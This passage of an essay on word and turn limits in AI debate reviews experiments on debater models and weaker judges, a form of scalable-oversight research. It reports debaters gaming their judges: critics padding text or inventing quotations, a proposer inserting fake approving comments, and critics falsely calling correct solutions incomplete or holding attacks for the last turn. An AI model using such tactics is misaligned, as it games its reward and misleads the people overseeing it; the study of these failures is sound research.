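Courts can find it hard to refuse lawyers extra pages, though, because refusing may mean deciding the case without hearing properly from one side. The UCL Practitioner's *Judge Kozinski on overlength briefs in the Ninth Circuit* (2016) describes a case in which California's attorney general wanted 14 extra pages. The court agreed, but Kozinski dissented, complaining that lawyers wait until the last minute to file "chubby briefs and dare us to bounce them".

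In an AI debate, someone would have to decide on these requests for extra words. The opponent can't, because the debate is zero-sum and they would always refuse. The judge would have to read the longer case to see whether it needed the extra words, which uses up the time the limit was meant to save. A separate model could compare the longer case with a shortened version and check whether the shortened one leaves out a necessary step. This model shouldn't tell the judge who asked, in case the judge treats the request as a sign of weakness.

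But this model could be fooled too. If it gives more room to complex cases, dishonest debaters will learn to make their cases look complex. An obfuscated argument with 1,000 steps would seem to need far more room than an honest one with 60.

Debaters would also need a reason not to ask too often. A lawyer has to spend time on a request and may annoy the court, but a model can write a thousand requests with little effort. The obvious deterrent is to deduct a small number of points, as with recursion payments. The deduction has to apply to every request, because if it applied only to successful ones, debaters would lose nothing by making hopeless ones.

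The charge can't be too high if the model grants few requests. Suppose a win is worth 1 point and extra room would raise an honest debater's chance of winning by 10 percentage points. If the model grants one request in five, asking is worth only

0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02 points.

A charge of 0.05 points would stop the honest debater from asking for more room. But if the model can recognise when an honest debater needs more room, and grants four in five of those requests, asking is worth 0.08 points, which is more than the charge, so the debater would still ask. The charge therefore works only as well as the model's decisions about which requests to grant. If extra room helps dishonest debaters just as much and the model can't tell the two apart, no charge will deter dishonest debaters without also deterring honest ones.

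The Ninth Circuit avoids some of these decisions by granting extra length automatically. In death penalty cases, each main brief can have 21,000 words. Parties with separate lawyers get 1,400 extra words if they file a joint brief, and so does a party answering it. Designers of AI debates could likewise set longer limits for certain kinds of question, such as whether a large program is safe. Debaters don't choose the question, so they couldn't get more room by making their arguments look complicated.

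When one debater uses extra words, giving the other the same number helps less if the judge expects an answer to every claim, because refuting a claim takes more words than asserting it. It works better when debaters argue by quotation, because the honest debater can answer only the worst of the added claims.

Designers could adapt a simpler method from policy debate, where each team has a fixed amount of preparation time to use between whichever speeches it likes. An AI debater with 3,000 words for all its replies could use 2,000 of them to explain one difficult step. It wouldn't need anyone's approval, but it would have only 1,000 words left for everything else. If the step takes 4,000 words to explain, the debater still needs a higher limit.

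## What experiments show about longer and shorter debates

Most experiments on debate length vary the number of turns but not the length of each turn. None of the experiments described here isolates the effect of a word limit on both debaters. One compares three limits on critiques, but with only one run per limit.

The main results come from five sets of experiments in 2026. In four of them, a proposer writes a solution to a problem, a critic comments on it, and a judge decides whether the solution is correct. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared full debates with debates that stop after the critic's opening statement. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, measured whether the proposer's answers improved when a critique and then a reply were added. A set of training runs from July compared two-turn and four-turn debates. *Debate Training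 Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, trained debaters under a limit on critiques. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested people and language models on the same kind of short debate between two opposing statements.

| Study | Debaters | Judge | Limit per turn | Turns | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasky and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and gpt-oss models | A weaker model from the same family | Not part of the comparison | Solution and critique, with or without two rounds of replies | Replies made no clear difference |
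| Arcadia Alignment | Mainly Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mainly Qwen3.6-35B | One to three paragraphs for critiques and replies | One, two or three | A reply helped on code and puzzles but hurt on formal proofs |
| July training runs | Qwen3-30B | Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-30B | 768 tokens | One, two or four | Answers improved, but critics learned to mislead the judge |
| *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 50, 100 or 150 words for critiques, none for solutions | One, two or three | The three limits gave similar results; a reply helped a weakened judge |
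| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | Claude Opus 4.5 | People and eight language models | 100 words | Three per side | People improved; results for models were mixed |

### Limiting the critic's words

In the Google DeepMind experiment, a model playing Alice solves a competition mathematics problem with no word limit. The same model, playing Bob, then argues that the solution is wrong. The fixed, weaker judge gives eight separate verdicts. If six of them favour Alice, she scores 0.75 and Bob scores 0.25. Bob also loses points in proportion to how far he exceeds his word limit. This resembles the format in which one side writes its whole case and the other makes a limited reply.

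The researchers added the word limit because, in early runs without one, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long text. The blog version of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* adds that accuracy collapsed in those runs. Accuracy did not collapse with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, and Alice's best accuracy was similar under all three. At 150 words, Bob used more bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the debate, but Alice's accuracy stayed stable.

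This is fairly good evidence that this judge needed some limit on critiques. It is weak evidence that 50 words work as well as 150, because chance differences between single runs could hide a real effect. The researchers also gave no figures for the runs without a limit.

They combined the three runs with a fourth that used a different prompt. At their best, the solutions were right 74.7% of the time. Training Alice against the judge with no critic reached 72.6%, and training her on the correct answers reached 77.3%. Debate therefore closed

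(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. A bigger advantage appeared later in training, when accuracy fell without a critic but held up with one.

In one published debate, Bob refutes Alice's wrong answer in about 70 words. The problem is to find the smallest possible product of two sums that add up to 8. Alice answers about 15.86, slightly below the true minimum of about 15.97. Bob points out that her answer depends on a value that no three positive numbers can produce, because the cubic equation for those numbers has only one real solution at that value. The judge writes more than a thousand words checking this before ruling for Bob.

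Bob could be brief because the judge worked out the rest. This is fine when the judge is a cheap model that can do the mathematics. A human judge would have to do the same work, and a layperson might need Bob to explain what a cubic equation has to do with the problem. Limiting the critic's words can therefore give the judge more work, even though there is less to read.

The researchers accept that their limit may prevent Bob from fully explaining subtle errors. This is probably less of a problem in competition mathematics, because a critic can often point to one wrong line.

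The researchers also limited Alice's text, in a version without Bob. She had to write her solution in numbered steps, each with a character limit. Her accuracy peaked at a lower level than without these rules and later fell faster. The researchers suspect that following the format took some of the model's capacity away from the mathematics. They changed the layout and the length together, so the length limit itself may not have caused the worse results, but the experiment is at least a reason for caution about forcing a solution into small pieces.

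Without an opponent, Alice learned to abuse her unlimited space by filling her solutions with imaginary comments from Bob and the judge approving of her work. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's own responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob in the game, Alice didn't develop these tricks even though she still had no word limit, so an opponent can apparently discourage some kinds of padding.

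### Early experiments on the number of turns

Much of the work from 2022 to 2024 used multiple-choice questions about long stories. The debaters could usually read the story, but the judge could see only the passages they quoted. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tested debates of one and two turns with human debaters and judges. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, neither length made the judges significantly more accurate.

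In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), human judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% of the time after consultancy, in which one person argues for one answer with no opponent. When AI systems did the arguing, the figures were 78% for debate and 80% for consultancy, too close to tell apart.

Repetition may be one reason. In the AI debates, 35% of the quoted text repeated something the debaters had already quoted, compared with 3% in the human debates. The AI debaters also quoted less than half as densely as the human debaters. The judge can't see the story, so an extra turn helps little if the debater fills it with a quotation the judge has already read.

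Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran debates of up to six rounds between copies of GPT-4 Turbo. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and weaker judges, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, became significantly less accurate after the second. Khan and colleagues suggest that the debater defending the wrong answer became more persuasive as the debate went on, and that better quotations from its opponent might have reduced the decline in accuracy.

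In consultancy, by contrast, judges became more accurate with more rounds. Khan and colleagues think that being able to ask questions made these judges less inclined to agree with the consultant. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found no gain from more turns.

An opponent can also improve an argument without answering it. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained debaters in a one-turn format, so neither side could rebut the other. They compared these debaters with trained consultants, showing the judge one consultant's case for each answer. Judges were more accurate after reading the trained debaters' speeches, even though both formats gave them two separate speeches. Debaters who compete during training may learn to write more informative openings.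 If so, an experiment that only removes replies from finished debates will not measure everything an opponent contributes.

### When a reply helps

Elasky and colleagues removed replies in this way. Their critic reads the proposer's solution and chooses whether to agree with it. In a full debate, both sides then write two rounds of simultaneous speeches. Finally, the judge accepts or rejects the solution.

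They score the judge with a measure called macro-F1. For correct solutions, the formula is

F1 = 2*A* ÷ (2*A* + *B* + *C*),

where *A* is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, *B* the number of wrong solutions it accepts and *C* the number of correct solutions it rejects. They do the same calculation for wrong solutions, with accepting and rejecting swapped, and average the two scores. A judge that accepts everything when 60.8% of solutions are correct has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

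The table shows the results from *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a post in which the same researchers add mathematics to their original tests on code and logic puzzles.

| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | With critique | With critique and replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
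| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Replies raised the score in four rows and lowered it in four, with an average change of −0.005. The largest change was a drop of 0.05 for the small Qwen3-4B judge in mathematics. A single critique made much more difference, raising the score by at least 0.068 in four rows and by no more than 0.023 in the others.

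The judges that gained little tended to summarise what the critic wrote instead of checking it. Even some better judges relied heavily on the critic. For Qwen3.5-122B and 35B, the judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it classified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Harder questions probably explain part of this gap, because critics make more mistakes on them. But if a judge follows the critic's first statement, two more rounds of argument are unlikely to help.

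Extra text from one side did more harm. When the proposer kept defending the solution with no critic, the judge's score in mathematics fell in all three rows, by 0.068 to 0.106. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the extra speeches led judges to agree with wrong solutions more often.

These results may not apply to debates in which the critic has to attack. Here, an honest critic can agree with a correct solution, which leaves nothing to reply to. A commenter on the post objected that a critic who can agree isn't really an opponent, and that the format is closer to an assisted grader. Elasky and colleagues accept that the format isn't adversarial and plan to test other versions in training.

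Arcadia Alignment instead told the critic to argue that every solution was wrong and forbade it to concede. The critic therefore attacked correct solutions too, and the proposer could rebut the false criticisms in a reply.

The study imitates training without changing the model. For each question, the researchers generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. They then simulated a proposer that writes *n* solutions and keeps the one most likely to convince the judge, a method known as best-of-*n*. If *N* solutions are ranked from worst to best by the judge's score, the chance that the proposer ends up with number *r* is

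(*r*/*N*)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)^*n*.

Out of 50 solutions, the top one has a 2% chance of being used if the proposer writes only one and an 18% chance if it writes ten. Selecting the most damaging critiques can make the critic stronger in the same way. Generating the text cost about $500 per question, so the main experiment covered only 28 questions.

The questions covered programming, ARC puzzles (working out a rule from examples of coloured grids) and proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check each step. In programming, as the proposer got better at choosing convincing solutions, the judge alone accepted more of them, but fewer were correct. A critique reversed this fall in accuracy, and a reply raised accuracy further. A reply also helped on ARC puzzles, but on Lean proofs it made the judge more likely to accept a proof and the chosen proofs less accurate. The researchers saw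 similar patterns in 30 randomly selected questions.

Choosing the most damaging critique instead of a typical one made almost no difference overall. According to a follow-up comment, averaging the judge's score over several critiques helps a lot. A designer whose judge can read only 600 words might therefore do better with four independent 150-word critiques than with one long critique, though the study didn't compare the two.

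The Google DeepMind researchers found that the value of a reply also depends on the judge. They weakened their judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and keeping its visible response under fifty words. With this judge, verdicts were most reliable when Alice could reply to Bob's critique, less reliable when the debate ended with the critique, and least reliable with Alice's solution alone. The reply brought Alice's accuracy close to what she achieved with the normal judge and no reply. In early runs with the normal judge, a reply brought no benefit.

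The weakened judge couldn't solve the problems and often believed Bob when he invented quotations from Alice's solution. In one debate, Bob told the judge to look closely at Alice's use of calculus but didn't name an error. Alice replied in fewer than a hundred words that her calculation was standard and correct, and the judge ruled for her. Alice also learned to use capital letters and make accusations about Bob.

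### Calling a correct solution incomplete

In the July training runs, two copies of Qwen3-30B debated questions from the harder levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. In the short version, one copy proposed a solution and the other critiqued it. In the long version, the proposer then replied and the critic made a final statement. Each text could have up to 768 tokens, several times the limits in the Google DeepMind experiment.

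The proposer's answers became more accurate in every run. With the weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B, both versions of debate did better than training the proposer against the judge alone but worse than training on correct answers. With Qwen3-30B as the judge, all the methods did about equally well. These results come from a single random seed, so another run might rank the methods differently.

Meanwhile, the critic learned to call correct solutions incomplete, repeatedly saying in strong language that they didn't meet the standard of a full proof. In the four-turn debates, it also learned to start by saying that the solution appeared correct and then attack it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. After the first 50 training steps, the weaker judge's verdicts became much less accurate in these debates, mainly because it rejected more correct solutions. The same happened to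 the stronger judge, but more slowly.

The answers could still improve because training compares several solutions to the same problem. Suppose the proposer writes eight solutions, of which four are correct, and the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones. The average score is 6%, so a correct solution scores four points above average and a wrong one four points below. Training therefore still favours correct solutions, even though the judge rejects nine out of ten of them. That rejection rate may be acceptable to a developer who uses the debate only to train the proposer, but not to one who relies on the verdicts to decide which answers to trust.

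A critic's complaint that a solution is incomplete is particularly hard to answer within a word limit, because every readable solution leaves out some steps. If the proposer adds a missing step, the critic can ask for proof of that step too. Giving both sides more words doesn't stop this, and a tight limit forces the honest proposer to leave out more steps for the critic to challenge.

A better rule would require the critic to name the missing step and explain how the answer could be wrong without it, so that the critic has to defend a specific claim. But an instruction alone probably won't work. The Google DeepMind researchers told Bob to confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that would change the answer, yet he still rarely conceded late in training. The reward has to enforce the rule, for example by deducting points when the proposer can show that a complaint is irrelevant. The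 researchers who did the July runs suggest a similar penalty.

They also suggest having both sides write their final statements at the same time, to prevent last-turn attacks. This would work best alongside a ban on new arguments. Giving the proposer the last word is simpler, but a dishonest proposer could make a false claim that nobody can answer.

Speaking last doesn't always give the critic a decisive advantage. In the main Google DeepMind experiment, the critic, Bob, speaks last, and the judge is still fairly reliable. In one debate, Alice correctly finds that a problem has two solutions, 64 and ¼. Bob objects that she hasn't proved they are the only ones. The judge sees that she reduced the problem to a quadratic equation, which has only two roots, and rules for her.

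The 150-word maximum may not be the reason for this. Critics in the July runs had more room and caused more trouble, but those runs also used different models and problems. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* points out that the July models could already solve most of their problems before training. If 95% of solutions are correct, an honest critic usually has nothing to criticise, and a critic rewarded only for rejections can get more reward by making false complaints. With harder problems, the critic has more real errors to find.

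### Long reasoning and long debates

A debate with more turns also uses more computation, which could improve the answers even if the arguments were useless. Arcadia Alignment checked for this by letting the proposer think longer before answering, with no critic. They gave it as many extra tokens as the longest critique and reply combined.

Debate still gave better answers on programming problems and ARC puzzles, but extra thinking worked better on Lean proofs. A Lean proof is a sequence of commands in which each one has to work on what the previous ones produced, so the proposer benefits from more time to get the sequence right. In a reply, the proposer can defend a faulty proof but can't repair it, because the rules forbid rewriting it.

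A program can check a Lean proof without a debate, so the result matters more for other tasks that depend on long chains of reasoning, such as planning a research project. For these, a designer could let the debaters reason at length in private and limit only what the judge reads, as Google DeepMind did.

Private reasoning can also make the visible text clearer. Arcadia turned it off to save money, so the critics had to think in front of the judge. They often listed several supposed errors and withdrew them before finding a real one, and by then the judge had become suspicious. A critic that could reason privately could show the judge only the real error. A tight limit without private reasoning would probably cut the critic off before it reached that error.

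In one of Arcadia's example problems, a marker starts at the centre of several equally long paths and moves at random to a neighbouring point until it has visited every point. The task is to find the average number of moves this takes. The proposed program uses the formula *N* × *M* × (*N* × *M* + *N* − 1) for *N* paths of length *M*, which correctly gives 20 for two paths of length two.

For two paths of length one, the formula gives 6, but the correct answer is 5. The first move reaches one end, and getting from there to the other end takes four more moves on average. In one critique, the answer is miscalculated as 6, and the conclusion is that the formula matches by accident. The judge then gives the program a 59% chance of being correct. In another critique, the answer is given as 4 and the conclusion is that the formula has failed, and the judge's estimate falls to zero.

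The second critique convinces the judge of the correct conclusion, but its calculation is wrong. Both critiques are more than 200 words long, while the correct counterexample fits in about forty. Getting the small calculation right would have helped either critic more than extra words.

### People reading 600 words

The October experiment is the best recent evidence on whether people can learn from short debates. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known topics in science and technology. Each side had three turns of about 100 words, so a judge read roughly 600 words, or three minutes of reading at 200 words a minute. Both sides wrote at the same time in each round, so neither had the last word.

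Judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. The starting figure was low partly because the researchers wanted about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Consultancy didn't improve accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

Language model judges often had the right answer before reading the debates, so they had less room to improve. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read them, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that drop could be due to chance. Debates with the same 100-word limit may therefore improve one judge's verdicts and worsen another's.

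Human accuracy improved to 57.6%, but more than two in five judgments were still wrong. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* says the 600-word limit was meant to keep readers' attention, but doesn't compare it with other lengths. Some judges may have needed a longer explanation, and others may have stopped reading carefully before the end.

Adding judges may be a better use of reading time than adding words. When the researchers combined the answers of groups of human judges in a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Five people reading 600 words each read as much in total as one person reading 3,000. The experiment didn't compare those two options, but the comparison would help designers who have a fixed budget for human judges.

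### The missing experiment

None of these experiments can show what happens when a word limit is shorter than the shortest honest explanation, because the researchers didn't measure how long that explanation had to be. A 100-word limit may be more than enough to explain an arithmetic mistake but too short to answer a question that needs three unfamiliar definitions.

A better experiment would start by measuring how much room an honest explanation needs. For each question, an expert writes an honest explanation and shortens it step by step. Different groups of judges read each version with no opponent, then answer a follow-up question that they can get right only if they understood the explanation. The shortest version that lets 90% of judges answer correctly gives the required number of words, *L*, and the number of separate claims, *s*. The researchers should measure these separately for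 people and models, because an explanation that is complete for one may not be complete for the other.

They would then vary the word limit and the claim limit independently. Suppose an explanation takes 300 words and contains three claims. As in the earlier examples, a bare claim takes 15 words and a reply takes 60. The table shows what an honest debater could do with the same total word limit as the opponent.

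| Words per side | Three claims each | Twelve claims each | No claim limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Explanation doesn't fit | Explanation doesn't fit | Explanation doesn't fit |
| 300 | Explain, but not reply | Explain, but not reply | Explain, but not reply |
| 600 | Explain and answer all 3 | Explain and answer 5 of 12 | Explain and answer 5 of 40 |
| 1,200 | Explain and answer all 3 | Explain and answer all 12 | Explain and answer 15 of 80 |

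If lack of room is the main problem, verdicts should become much more accurate when the word limit rises from 150 to 300, whatever the claim limit. If flooding is the main problem, accuracy should fall when the claim limit is removed, especially at 600 and 1,200 words. If judges treat one exposed flaw as enough, removing the claim limit should make little difference. The experiment should also include 300-word explanations with twelve claims, which a three-claim limit would exclude at any word limit.

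Everything except the word and claim limits has to stay the same, including the number of turns and the amount of private reasoning. The researchers should run each debate in both speaking orders, number the claims, and count a claim as defeated if the opponent refutes any part of it. They also need to train or select debaters separately for each combination of limits, because cutting a 1,200-word speech down to 150 words wouldn't show what a debater who had learned to use 150 words would write.

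The experiment would need a lot of judges. To have about an 80% chance of detecting an increase in accuracy from 70% to 80% between two combinations, each one needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 290 judgements.

For all twelve combinations, that is about 3,500 judgements. Testing whether the claim limit matters more at one word limit than another takes about 580 judgements in each of four combinations, or 2,300 in total, assuming the difference is again ten points. The October experiments collected 507 human judgements. Researchers could run all twelve combinations with model judges and then use human judges for the four that matter most, such as 300 and 1,200 words with and without a three-claim limit.
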